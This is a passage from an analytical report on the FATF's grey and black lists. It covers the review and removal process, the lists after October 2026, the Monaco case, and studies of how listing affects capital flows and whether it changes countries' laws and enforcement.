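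The review group also examines countries that refuse to join the FATF or a regional body, or that fail to publish their evaluations on time. Any delegation can nominate a country too, based on "direct and specific knowledge", for example that the country has seriously weakened its laws since its last evaluation.

But referral doesn't always lead to active review. The review group gives priority to FATF members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits) exceeds $10 billion. It can exempt a country in this last category if the UN classes it as least developed and the group agrees that it poses no significant risk. The other countries wait in a pool, and the group can call them for review at any time. The FATF says it revised the process to focus its lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial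 system and to support those with little capacity. The thresholds should also direct pressure towards countries with foreign banking business to lose, although Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, all among the least developed, are still on the grey list.

### Observation, commitment and publication

A country under active review first gets an observation period, generally 12 months, or two years for most of the least developed countries. If it completes or largely completes its recommended actions in that time, it leaves the process without being put on the grey list. As with Thompson's successful threats, a researcher who studies only listed countries will miss any reforms that the prospect of listing produced.

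If important tasks remain, the review group draws up a revised plan with deadlines, usually called an action plan, and asks the country for a "high-level political commitment" to it. Once the country has agreed and the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF publishes the country's name. The grey list therefore consists of countries that have promised to reform. They agree partly under pressure, because a government that refuses faces a harsher public statement.

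The timing of these steps matters for the short-sighted government modelled in the previous section. A published evaluation makes weak enforcement easier to detect and harder to excuse, and fixed deadlines mean that officials could face consequences within a few years. But a government that neglects supervision today may leave office before the evaluators arrive, and its successor then has at least another year before the country can be listed.

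### Who decides, and what consensus means

The plenary formally makes every decision, but regional Joint Groups of officials do much of the work beforehand. They examine a country's progress and make a proposal to the review group. If the Joint Group agrees on a proposal, it goes forward unless there is a consensus to change it. One friendly government in the plenary therefore can't overturn a finding that a country has completed only half its tasks, because it would have to persuade the rest.

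If a Joint Group can't agree, the issue passes to the review group and then to the plenary. If members still disagree, the country's existing rating, the wording of its task or its place in the review process stays the same. This makes it difficult to remove a country from the list early. It can also protect a country from escalation, since the FATF needs plenary consensus to adopt a new public statement.

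These rules limit what a powerful member can do alone. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official allies of the United States have appeared on the grey list. But the consensus rule can also protect a country with enough influence to prevent agreement, so the FATF may not treat powerful states as strictly as others.

### Removal or escalation

Listed countries normally report to their Joint Group at every second plenary, and more often if they miss most of their deadlines. When the review group finds that a country has completed its plan, it recommends an on-site visit. A team of at least five people usually spends two days there meeting officials, private firms and a minister. The team checks that the reforms are in place, that the authorities are keeping them up and that the government intends to continue. The review group considers the team's report at its next meeting and,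 if satisfied, proposes removing the country from the list.

The FATF must visit a country before taking it off the list, so a country can stay listed for reasons that have little to do with its financial laws. Syria and Yemen had largely completed their original plans by 2014, but war prevented the inspections.

A country that makes too little progress can move to the blacklist. About a year after the political commitment, the review group reviews the whole plan. It may find progress insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most of its tasks or has stopped cooperating. The FATF then issues a statement asking its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers, transactions and the origin of funds. If the country still does not act, the FATF may call for countermeasures, such as limits on business with the country or a ban on opening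 branches there.

If one of its own members fails to complete its recommended actions, the FATF can also send a high-level mission to the country's ministers, issue a formal statement against it and eventually consider suspending or ending its membership. The FATF suspended Russia for a different reason, its war against Ukraine, and left the suspension in place in June 2026.

### The lists after October 2026

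The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the grey list of 19 June, named 22 jurisdictions. The FATF had just added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia after successful visits. At the plenary that ended on 30 October, it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Neither the American notice carried by Newsroom America nor Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026) mentions any additions, which leaves 18.

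| List | What the FATF asks of other governments | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Grey list** | To take the findings into account, with no call for enhanced due diligence | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
| **Blacklist** | To require enhanced due diligence | Myanmar |
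| **Blacklist** | To apply countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |

Vietnam may be the country to watch because the FATF put it on notice in October for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters).

### How the standards become law

A Recommendation does not bind banks until a government or regulator turns it into a domestic rule. Governments have a strong reason to do this, because evaluators give credit only for laws and other measures that are in force.

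Recommendation 19 asks governments to require banks to apply enhanced due diligence to business with listed countries when the FATF calls for it. It also asks governments to be able to apply countermeasures. The Recommendation is soft law, but evaluators rate countries on it, so a government that ignored the FATF's calls concerning Iran would risk a worse rating of its own. The FATF thus uses peer review to get countries to penalise one another without a treaty obliging them to.

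The FATF makes no such call for countries on its grey list, but regulators may still want firms to pay attention to the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to consider the listed countries' risks when assessing clients and transactions, while acknowledging that the FATF was not asking for enhanced due diligence.

Under the European Union's anti-money laundering directive of 2015, the European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the EU, and banks and other regulated businesses must apply enhanced checks to dealings connected with those countries. The Commission largely follows the FATF, so a grey-listing can lead to a legal duty to make these checks throughout the EU, even though the FATF does not request them when it grey-lists a country.

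The two lists still differ. Bulgaria could never appear on the EU's list because it is a member state. *Major milestone for Monaco* (Povey, 2026) reports that the Commission moved in December 2026 to add Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. It does not mention Bosnia and Herzegovina among the additions, although that country joined the grey list on the same day as Iraq. The Commission also tried to act more independently in 2019, when it proposed a list of 23 jurisdictions that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but the member governments unanimously rejected it. According to Zerden, Morse treats this failure as evidence of the FATF's unusual expertise and legitimacy. It may also show that governments more readily accept a verdict from a body in which they have taken part.

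American law gives the Treasury stronger tools. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or a whole country as a "primary money laundering concern". At the extreme, it can forbid American banks to hold correspondent accounts, through which foreign banks make payments in dollars, for that bank or for banks in that country. Section 312 requires extra care with accounts for banks licensed in a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative, provided that the United States belongs to that body and agrees with the designation. In Morse's view, the FATF's lists spare the United States some of the political trouble of threatening countries alone.

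The UN Security Council has also supported the standards, though mostly without making them binding. In resolution 1617 of 2005, it "strongly urges" all UN members to implement the Recommendations. Other resolutions impose legal obligations on the same subjects, such as resolution 1373 of 2001, which requires every state to make terrorist financing a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. The FATF's standards set out how to do this. A country that fails on these points may therefore be breaking international law as well as a Recommendation, but the legal obligation comes from the Council.

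The most immediate danger to a bank comes from its own supervisor. In October 2024, Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. The case did not arise from a grey-listing, but penalties that large give compliance departments good reason to be cautious about any customer a regulator might later call risky.

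Banks may also restrict business with a grey-listed country when no rule requires it, which Morse calls "unofficial market enforcement". A listed government can't stop this by lobbying the FATF, because the banks make their own decisions. Banks inside the country face more questions and higher costs in their foreign dealings, and they press their government to satisfy the FATF. Zerden cites Morse's case studies of Thailand and the Philippines, where such domestic pressure helped produce new legislation. This pressure depends on banks expecting to lose money, and the size of the actual loss is disputed.

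### Monaco, from listing to removal

Monaco has fewer than 40,000 inhabitants and a large private banking business. It is not a member of the FATF. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money laundering body, evaluated it and adopted the report in December 2022. During the observation period, Monaco set up a new authority that combined its financial intelligence unit with its supervisor. The FATF still found that important work remained and put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024.

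The action plan dealt more with enforcement than with passing laws. Monaco had to give its investigators and courts more resources, punish firms that broke the rules, seize more suspected criminal property at home, and ask foreign authorities more often to trace and seize criminal assets abroad. It also had to better understand the risks from tax fraud committed in other countries, a concern for Monaco as a tax haven.

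In June 2026 the FATF made a preliminary finding that Monaco had substantially completed the plan, but it still had to carry out an on-site assessment (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). In September Monaco's committee on money laundering met to review progress before the planned visit (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*). The FATF removed Monaco from its grey list on 30 October, crediting it with better international cooperation, tougher penalties, more resources and greater efforts to seize assets (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Monaco must keep working with MONEYVAL to maintain these improvements.

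Monaco had begun to reform before it was listed, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the grey list added. Nearly four years passed between Monaco's evaluation and its removal from the list, where it spent 28 months. Prince Albert II reigned throughout and, unlike many elected leaders, could expect to benefit from the result.

The European Commission added Monaco to its own list in June 2025, a year after the FATF listed the country. On 7 December 2026 the Commission announced that it would remove Monaco, along with Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Namibia. Povey writes that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU must first examine the decision, which takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. Until then European businesses must keep applying enhanced checks to clients connected with Monaco, although the FATF no longer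 lists the country and did not call for such checks when it did.

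## Does grey-listing cost a country money?

Grey-listing probably reduces the money that flows into a country, though some researchers find no effect. Estimates of the fall in capital inflows range from roughly zero to 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP.

Most studies of grey-listing's financial effects test the theory of market enforcement, which Morse set out in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). The theory holds that banks and investors will penalise a listed country even when no rule requires it. It requires that the organisation publishing the list be a credible judge of what states do and that the states compete for capital. Under those conditions, a listing also helps banks and investors predict how others will treat the country. Morse reports that international banks moved resources away from listed states.

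### From a listing to a bank's decision

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes how a bank weighs the revenue from a customer against the risk that a regulator will later punish it for serving that customer. Careful checks reduce the risk but cost money, so the bank looks for the level of checking that minimizes the combined cost of the checks and the remaining risk. A grey-listing signals that customers connected with the country need closer checks, so the bank has to spend more on them, and some stop being profitable.

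Enhanced checks can be expensive compared with what an account is worth. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank for which a typical correspondent account cost no more than £2,400 to maintain, while enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000. If an account costs £2,400 to maintain and earns £10,000 a year (an invented figure), the bank makes £7,600 without the extra checks and £600 with the cheapest ones, but loses £12,400 with the most expensive. The bank can therefore have good reason to close the account even if it doesn't suspect the foreign bank of wrongdoing.

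Banks are de-risking when they end or refuse whole classes of business. This also affects people who have never dealt with the bank that withdraws, because a bank that loses its direct link to a country has to send payments through a third bank elsewhere, which is slower and more expensive. Collin and colleagues cite figures for 2012 to 2015 in which a 1 per cent fall in a country's correspondent banks went with a fall of 0.82 per cent in the number of cross-border payments and 1.3 per cent in their value. They warn that cause and effect could run either way, since banks also close links that carry little business.

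De-risking is much broader than grey-listing. *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (Morse 2019) cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 75 per cent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from correspondent relationships. Banks were also responding to higher compliance costs and to heavy fines, which in the United States peaked at $15 billion in 2014. A count of closed accounts therefore can't show how many closed because of a listing.

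Evidence is mixed on whether bad publicity costs banks money. Collin and colleagues cite research suggesting that lost business and higher borrowing costs take over seven times as much from a firm punished for financial misconduct as the fine itself. But Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, found that financial institutions did not lose money after news that they were involved in a money-laundering investigation. Supervision seems to matter more than bad publicity. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

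### Payments to listed countries

If banks avoid listed countries, those countries should receive fewer payments. Collin and colleagues tested this with records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The records gave monthly counts of customer payments between each pair of countries from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country was grey-listed, the rest of the world sent it 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. The number of payments it sent did not change consistently.

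Monthly data on actual payments suit the theory well, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, although they did not follow the plan completely. But the data show the number of payments, not their value, so a bank that stopped handling many small remittances would affect the result more than one that refused a few large transfers.

Collin and colleagues found that payments to listed countries were more likely to fall when they came from other countries with weak controls. They found no sign that payments from countries with strict supervision fell most, which is what should happen if fear of regulators drives banks away. Perhaps banks in weakly supervised countries worry most about losing their own foreign correspondents and avoid adding to their risk, but the payment records can't show why a bank acted.

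Fewer payments might also mean less trade. Exporters in developing countries often need a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the goods arrive, and a local bank without foreign partners has difficulty arranging one. In her draft on trade, Morse estimates that a year after a listing, a country's exports had fallen relative to those of unlisted countries in the same region. She gives the fall as 41 per cent in the summary and 53 per cent in the text. She found the decline only in countries where businesses run a high risk of expropriation or broken contracts.

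That estimate is far too large to accept without other evidence. A country that lost half its exports should lose far more than a tenth of its incoming payments. Collin and colleagues also found only limited evidence of any effect on trade. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, studied FATF evaluations instead of listings and found that stronger anti-money laundering policies reduced trade between two countries by 4 per cent, mainly in goods that launderers can easily use to disguise payments.

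### The dispute over Morse's result

For her main test of market enforcement, Morse used the cross-border liabilities of banks, which are mostly deposits and debt securities. Using quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 from the Bank for International Settlements, she found that a listing reduced these liabilities by roughly 14 to 16 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran the analysis in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* and traced the result to missing data.

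Morse's model included seven other economic variables, such as inflation, growth and debt, to separate the effect of a listing from other economic changes. The model left out a country's data for any quarter in which one of the seven figures was missing. This cut the number of observations from 3,288 to 656 and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10.

Among listed countries, the observations the model dropped tended to be quarters with high liabilities. The model also relied on comparing each country's liabilities while it was listed with its liabilities at other times, but some of the ten remaining countries had no unlisted quarters left to compare.

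Case-Ruchala and Nance then checked whether the result came from the control variables or from the sample. They first removed the controls but kept the same 656 observations, then ran the test without controls on all the available data. The coefficients are in logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.157 means a fall of about 14.5 per cent.

| Test | Observations | Listed countries | Coefficient | Change in bank liabilities |
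|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, with controls | 656 | 10 | −0.157 | −14.5% |
| Same observations, no controls | 656 | 10 | −0.148 | −13.8% |
| All available data, no controls | 2,680 | 47 | −0.029 | −2.9%, not statistically significant |

Removing the controls barely changed the estimate, but restoring the other 37 listed countries reduced it by four-fifths. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found a coding error in how Morse's model accounted for time trends, though correcting it made little difference.

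This is convincing evidence against applying Morse's figure to listed countries in general, but weaker evidence that listing has no effect. The standard error of the last estimate is 0.019, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6.4 per cent to a rise of about 0.8 per cent. That range includes a fall of 5 per cent, though a fall of 14 per cent is well outside it. The test on the full data also has no controls. Controls made no difference among ten listed countries, but they might among 47.

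In their 2024 article, the two researchers dealt with part of this problem by estimating the missing values of the controls, and again found no significant effect. They also tried a newer method designed for cases where countries join a list at different times. It gave an average fall of about 9.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 35 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise. This result is too imprecise to rule out either Morse's estimate or zero. With this method, they also found no significant effect on foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

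The article thanks Morse for her openness to debate, but she does not seem to have published a reply. The replication does not address her separate finding that listed countries pass laws against terrorist financing sooner.

### Capital inflows

Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a much larger effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. They first plotted quarterly capital flows around the time of a listing for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Inflows in the quarter of the listing were more than 6 per cent of GDP below normal and then recovered in a V shape. Outflows had already surged a few quarters earlier, perhaps because residents knew more than foreigners about what was coming.

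A plot like this can't separate the effect of grey-listing from the effects of other problems in the same countries. Kida and Paetzold therefore ran a regression on the 81 countries with enough data, 28 of which had been grey-listed. They had 2,842 possible control variables, counting transformations and combinations, and far too little data to include them all, so they chose among them with a machine-learning technique called the lasso. It penalises a model for every variable it uses, which leaves only those that noticeably improve the fit. They ran the lasso once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts a listing, then controlled for every variable that either run selected.

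"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" estimates that a listing lowers capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP.

The estimate rises from 4.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent when the period counted as the listing is extended from one quarter on either side of the announcement to four. Listings also made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, so a few bad episodes could strongly affect the result. By Kida and Paetzold's own comparison, only a quarter of the developing countries in their data suffered a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. It would be surprising if an average grey-listing did that much damage, since it involves no request to stop doing business with the country.

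Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, applied the same lasso technique to newer and more varied data. Their data covered 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed by the FATF, and included capital flows, foreign-exchange transactions and messages between banks. In the models with the most controls, they estimate that capital inflows fall by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when a country is grey-listed, about a third of Kida and Paetzold's estimate. A second machine-learning method, which allows for more complicated relationships among the variables, gave falls of 2.3 per cent for capital inflows and 1.8 per cent for bank inflows.

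After grey-listing, capital inflows fell by about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. They also fell more in countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital.

Without controls, the effect on bank inflows is not significant, much as in the replication of Morse. It becomes significant only after Lagarda and Verastegui add variables such as US interest rates. This is odd, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, and the model already removes whatever all countries have in common in that quarter. The similar figures from the second method are some reassurance.

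### What changes on the day of the listing

A listing usually follows a published evaluation and an observation period, so some investors may have left before the FATF acts. Comparing the quarters just before and after the listing will then miss part of the damage.

Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the effect of the listing itself using regression discontinuity in time. They fit one line to a country's inflows over the four quarters before the listing and another to the quarters from the listing onwards, then measure the gap between the lines at the listing date. If inflows would otherwise have continued smoothly, the listing caused the gap. Suppose inflows slide from 10 per cent of GDP to 8 per cent during the year before a listing, as investors prepare for it, and then drop to 6.5 per cent as soon as the country is listed. Because the method treats the earlier slide as a trend, the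 estimated loss is 1.5 percentage points, although inflows have fallen by 3.5 points in total.

With this method, bank inflows fall by 1.25 per cent of quarterly GDP at the listing, and capital inflows fall by 1.43 per cent. When Lagarda and Verastegui align the data with the first public announcement instead, the drops are a little larger, at 1.55 and 1.60 per cent, so some of the adjustment seems to happen before the listing.

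To check whether something else that happens whenever the FATF meets had caused the drops, they reassigned each country's listing 500 times to other dates on which the FATF issued statements. The average drop after these false listings was close to zero. Oil prices, US bond yields and other global indicators did not jump on the true listing dates.

Those checks deal with events that affect all countries. They do less to rule out a political or banking crisis in the listed country during the same quarter. Quarterly data are also poorly suited to studying a single day. The FATF published its June 2026 list on the 19th, so the method would count that quarter as a newly added country's first on the list, even though the country was listed for less than two weeks of it.

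The method also cannot show why inflows drop. Lagarda and Verastegui believe that the listing triggers automatic checks inside banks, because many banks update their ratings of country risk only when the FATF publishes its statement. They report that banks in listed countries exchanged messages with a narrower range of foreign partners after the listing, which fits this explanation. But investors selling in response to the news would also cause a drop on the same date.

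Removal from the list brings back some of the money. Lagarda and Verastegui find that bank inflows rise by about 0.76 per cent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 0.86 per cent, which reverses around 60 per cent of the earlier drop (roughly 40 to 70 per cent across their tests). They interpret the partial recovery as a sign that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The other 30 to 60 per cent is not necessarily lost permanently, because the figures cover only the change around the date of removal. Inflows may also recover while the country is still listed, as Kida and Paetzold's V-shaped pattern suggests, or long after it has left.

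### Percentages of different things

The headline figures look more contradictory than they are because they measure different things.

| Study | Data | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received, monthly, 2004 to mid-2014 | 7–10% fewer |
| Morse | Bank liabilities, 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | About 14–16% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank liabilities, 47 listed countries, 2010–2015 | About 3% lower, not significant |
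| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, 28 listed countries, 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows, 45 listed countries, mostly 2005–2022 | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Bank liabilities are the total that banks owe at a given time, while capital inflows are the new money that arrives during a quarter. New lending to a country could stop for several months and reduce total liabilities only slightly, so a study of inflows may detect an effect that a study of liabilities misses.

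The use of quarterly GDP can also confuse readers. Take a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter. By Kida and Paetzold's estimate of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, a listing would reduce its capital inflows by $760 million in a quarter. A reader who applied that percentage to annual GDP would expect a loss of about $3 billion, which would be right only if inflows stayed that low for a whole year. Lagarda and Verastegui's range comes to between $130 million and $260 million a quarter. They put the total effect, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows, at 0.65 to 1.1 per cent of annual GDP, or $260 million to $440 million for this country.

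The evidence on outflows is the least settled. Collin and colleagues found no consistent change in payments sent, while Kida and Paetzold found that capital outflows rose before a country was listed and fell when it was listed. Lagarda and Verastegui's machine-learning estimates show capital outflows rising. For bank outflows at the listing date, they report a fall of 0.67 per cent of quarterly GDP in their tables but a rise of about 0.6 per cent in their text, and neither figure is significant.

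Different inflows can also move in different directions. Lee and colleagues found that stronger anti-money laundering policies raised foreign direct investment by 8 per cent but reduced trade. This may be because a company deciding whether to build a factory values better-run banks, while for a bank handling a small payment the policies mainly add paperwork. Lee and colleagues studied the policies rather than the listing meant to bring them about, so a country could lose investment when the FATF lists it and gain some after it reforms.

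None of the studies measures all the money that crosses a border. If banks become slow or expensive, people may turn to informal money transfer or cryptocurrency, and official statistics will show a loss even though some of the money still arrives. Kida and Paetzold looked for this in "net errors and omissions", the item that statisticians use to balance a country's international accounts. It rose slightly when a country was grey-listed, but by much less than inflows fell. Their data end in 2017, and stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, have since made it easier to bypass banks.

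### How banks use the lists

To explain their result, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed a small number of compliance experts and people who sell screening services to banks. They concluded that banks learn little from an FATF listing.

Banks can consult lists kept by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and the Bank of England, among others, on subjects from sanctions to money laundering. A compliance officer in an earlier study described about 420 lists, whose titles alone filled 35 pages at twelve to a page. Many of the lists conflict, and a bank that avoided every country flagged on any of them would have few places left to do business.

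Banks can also buy much more detailed information from specialist firms, which profile millions of people and companies, including their business partners, political connections and bad press. One of these firms showed the two researchers how its software traced links from a large oil and gas company to the people behind it and their associates. A bank with this information can keep a reliable exporter in a listed country as a client and reject a suspicious one in Switzerland.

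Employees of these firms say the FATF's lists carry no special weight in their software. Banks do have to show regulators that they take the lists into account, but Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect that this is often a formality. They also point to a 107-item questionnaire that banks use to assess one another, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks. Nine of the questions mention the FATF, but none mention its lists.

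The questionnaire is weak evidence because a bank can look up whether another bank's country is on the grey list and doesn't need to ask. The interviews are more informative, but they were few and mostly with people in rich countries, and firms that sell detailed customer profiles have an interest in calling country lists crude.

According to Lagarda and Verastegui, banks use software that clears most international payments without human involvement. When a country's rating gets worse, the software may stop a payment and send it to an employee for enhanced checks, which adds delay and expense. A bank can set up its software this way even where no law requires it.

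Both accounts can be partly right. Detailed information helps most when a customer brings in enough business to justify the work of using it. A large exporter may notice no difference, while a small local bank with a few thousand dollars of monthly business is not worth a proper investigation. Even a listing that carries little weight in the software could also push a customer already near the limit over it. Such effects would be small on average but severe for some customers, and studies of national totals would have difficulty detecting them.

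### How large the loss is likely to be

The best-supported finding is that less money reaches a country after a grey-listing. Collin and colleagues found this in payment records. Kida and Paetzold found it in capital flows, as did Lagarda and Verastegui. The replication of Morse is evidence against a large average effect on bank liabilities, but it does not rule out a fall of a few per cent. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates are the most believable ones for capital inflows, because they cover more listed countries and use three methods that give roughly similar results. The figures of 7.6 per cent of GDP for capital inflows and 41 to 53 per cent for exports are poor guides to what an average country should expect.

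A fall in foreign investment also differs from a loss of income. If foreigners invest $200 million less in a country, its people lose only what the money would have earned beyond the loan repayments and the investors' share of profits, plus the time and fees spent getting payments through. The damage could still be serious and quick for a country that needs foreign loans to pay for imports.

Nershi comes closer to measuring lost income, using the FATF's list of non-cooperative countries from the early 2000s. The method, synthetic control, combines data from several unlisted countries into a composite that closely tracks the listed country's economy before the listing. Any gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the listing's effect. Nershi found a significant fall in GDP per person in some of the listed countries. The result may not apply to today's grey list, because the earlier list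 used harsher language and countries had not agreed to an action plan before they appeared on it.

A drop in inflows within a few months of a listing is probably quick enough to matter even to the short-sighted government in the earlier model. The size of the drop varies with how much the country depends on foreign banks. If the country has little to do with them, the drop may be small, and a rational government would have little reason to spend money and political effort on reform. But governments have to decide before they know what a listing will cost them. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that a German finance ministry official answered "It's simply believed" when an interviewer asked him for an example of the financial harm that the lists were supposed to cause.

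## Do listed countries change their conduct or only their laws?

Listed countries usually change their laws, often quickly, but their prosecutors, regulators and banks change their conduct more slowly. The best evidence that conduct changes comes from countries that had to show convictions before the FATF would take them off the grey list.

### Laws against terrorist financing

In a talk on her book at the University of California, Los Angeles, Morse said that fewer than ten countries treated the financing of terrorism as a crime in 2001. About 20 had what she counts as a strong law against it by 2009, and more than 100 did by around 2015. The present listing system began in 2010, just as the increase started.

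Morse compares how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. After five years, almost 100 per cent of the listed countries had one, against about 25 per cent of the unlisted ones. She also describes listed countries as "eight times more likely" to adopt such a law, which makes sense as a comparison of rates. Among countries still without the law, a listed one would be eight times as likely as an unlisted one to pass it in any given month. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still lack the law after five years, about 10 per cent of listed countries (0.75⁸) should lack it. The other 90 per cent would have passed it, which is close to what Morse reports.

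In 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law on terrorist financing, compared with about 20 per cent of the countries that the FATF never listed. Yet the listed countries went on to adopt comprehensive laws much sooner than unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil. It seems unlikely that so many listed governments did so because they cared more about terrorist financing than Germany did.

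Part of this result follows from how the list works. A listed country without a proper terrorist financing offence usually has to create one under its action plan, so Morse is measuring whether governments did what they had to do to get off the list. Listed and unlisted countries also faced other pressure. In 2015 the FATF checked the terrorist financing laws of 194 jurisdictions, and 27 of them expanded their laws during that review. But pressure on both groups should have narrowed the gap between them, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so large.

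The same exercise showed that much can depend on a law's wording. By the end, 98 per cent of the jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a separate crime, but only 71 per cent had made it a crime to fund a terrorist organisation for purposes unrelated to an attack, such as paying its rent.

### Law and practice in the FATF's ratings

The FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but practice was much worse. Some 52 per cent had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. Nershi notes that 96 per cent of states had largely or fully met the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet only 9 per cent of the 120 countries in the FATF's study investigated and prosecuted it effectively. Many prosecutions were simple cases against criminals who had laundered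 their own money, and few were against professional launderers.

FATF members did better than the countries that belong only to a regional body, though not well:

| Share of countries rated high or substantial | FATF members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% |
| Confiscating criminal property | 39% | 12% |
| Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | 71% | 25% |
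| Stopping terrorists from raising, moving and using money | 32% | 9% |

The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without looking at results. However, its comparison may overstate the gap between law and practice. The ratings for laws include improvements that countries made after their evaluations, while the ratings for effectiveness date from the original evaluations, some of which are years old. A country that failed on both counts in 2015 and then reformed both would appear in the 2022 figures to have good laws and poor enforcement.

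The newest figure on terrorist financing also shows weak enforcement. In July 2025 the FATF (2025) reported that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions it and its regional partners had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting those who finance terrorism. The ratings in the table imply a little over 60 per cent for the smaller group of countries assessed by the end of 2021. The 2025 total includes dozens of countries evaluated later, so the higher figure doesn't mean that enforcement got worse. Both figures combine listed and unlisted countries, so they can't show whether listing improved enforcement.

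Researchers disagree on whether these measures reduce terrorism. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws later suffer fewer and less deadly attacks, but warns that the same governments may also have been fighting terrorism in other ways. Ferencsik's *Mission Accomplished?* studied 138 countries and found no significant link between compliance with FATF standards and the number or cost of attacks. Attacks are a crude test because some need almost no financing and many countries suffer none in most years.

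### Asking for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested conduct without relying on FATF evaluators. A shell company has no real business, and a criminal who owns one anonymously can open accounts and move money in its name. FATF standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible.

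They randomly chose which email each firm received. In some emails, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. In others, he worked on government contracts in a country known for bribery, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the replies would show how firms reacted to the risk.

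Many firms never answered. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in developing countries and in tax havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Kenya was the only country where it was easier to get an untraceable company from an incorporation service than in the United States.

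In some emails the researchers mentioned the FATF by name and then asked the firm to ignore its rules. This made no significant difference to how many firms replied or how many complied. The three researchers later approached banks with similar requests. In a summary of the field experiments, Nershi writes that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and that wealthy countries were again among the worst.

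Some firms that asked for no documents at first might have demanded a passport before registering the company. Silence is also ambiguous, since a firm may have found the email suspicious or never read it. The shell-company emails are also well over a decade old. Even so, the ranking of countries is hard to reconcile with the lists. The small tax havens had faced blacklists and threats since 2000, and their firms asked for documents. No international body had ever listed the United States, and many American firms asked for none. This fits the view that outside pressure changes conduct, but it also suggests that the pressure went to the wrong places.

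### Real losses or a "rational myth"?

Governments try hard to leave the list even though banks often ignore the standards and researchers struggle to find large financial losses. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with "rational myths", an idea from sociology that John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. Rational myths are procedures that organisations adopt because everyone assumes a serious organisation must have them. The procedures look technical and impersonal, so outsiders take them as a sign of good performance and seldom check what they achieve.

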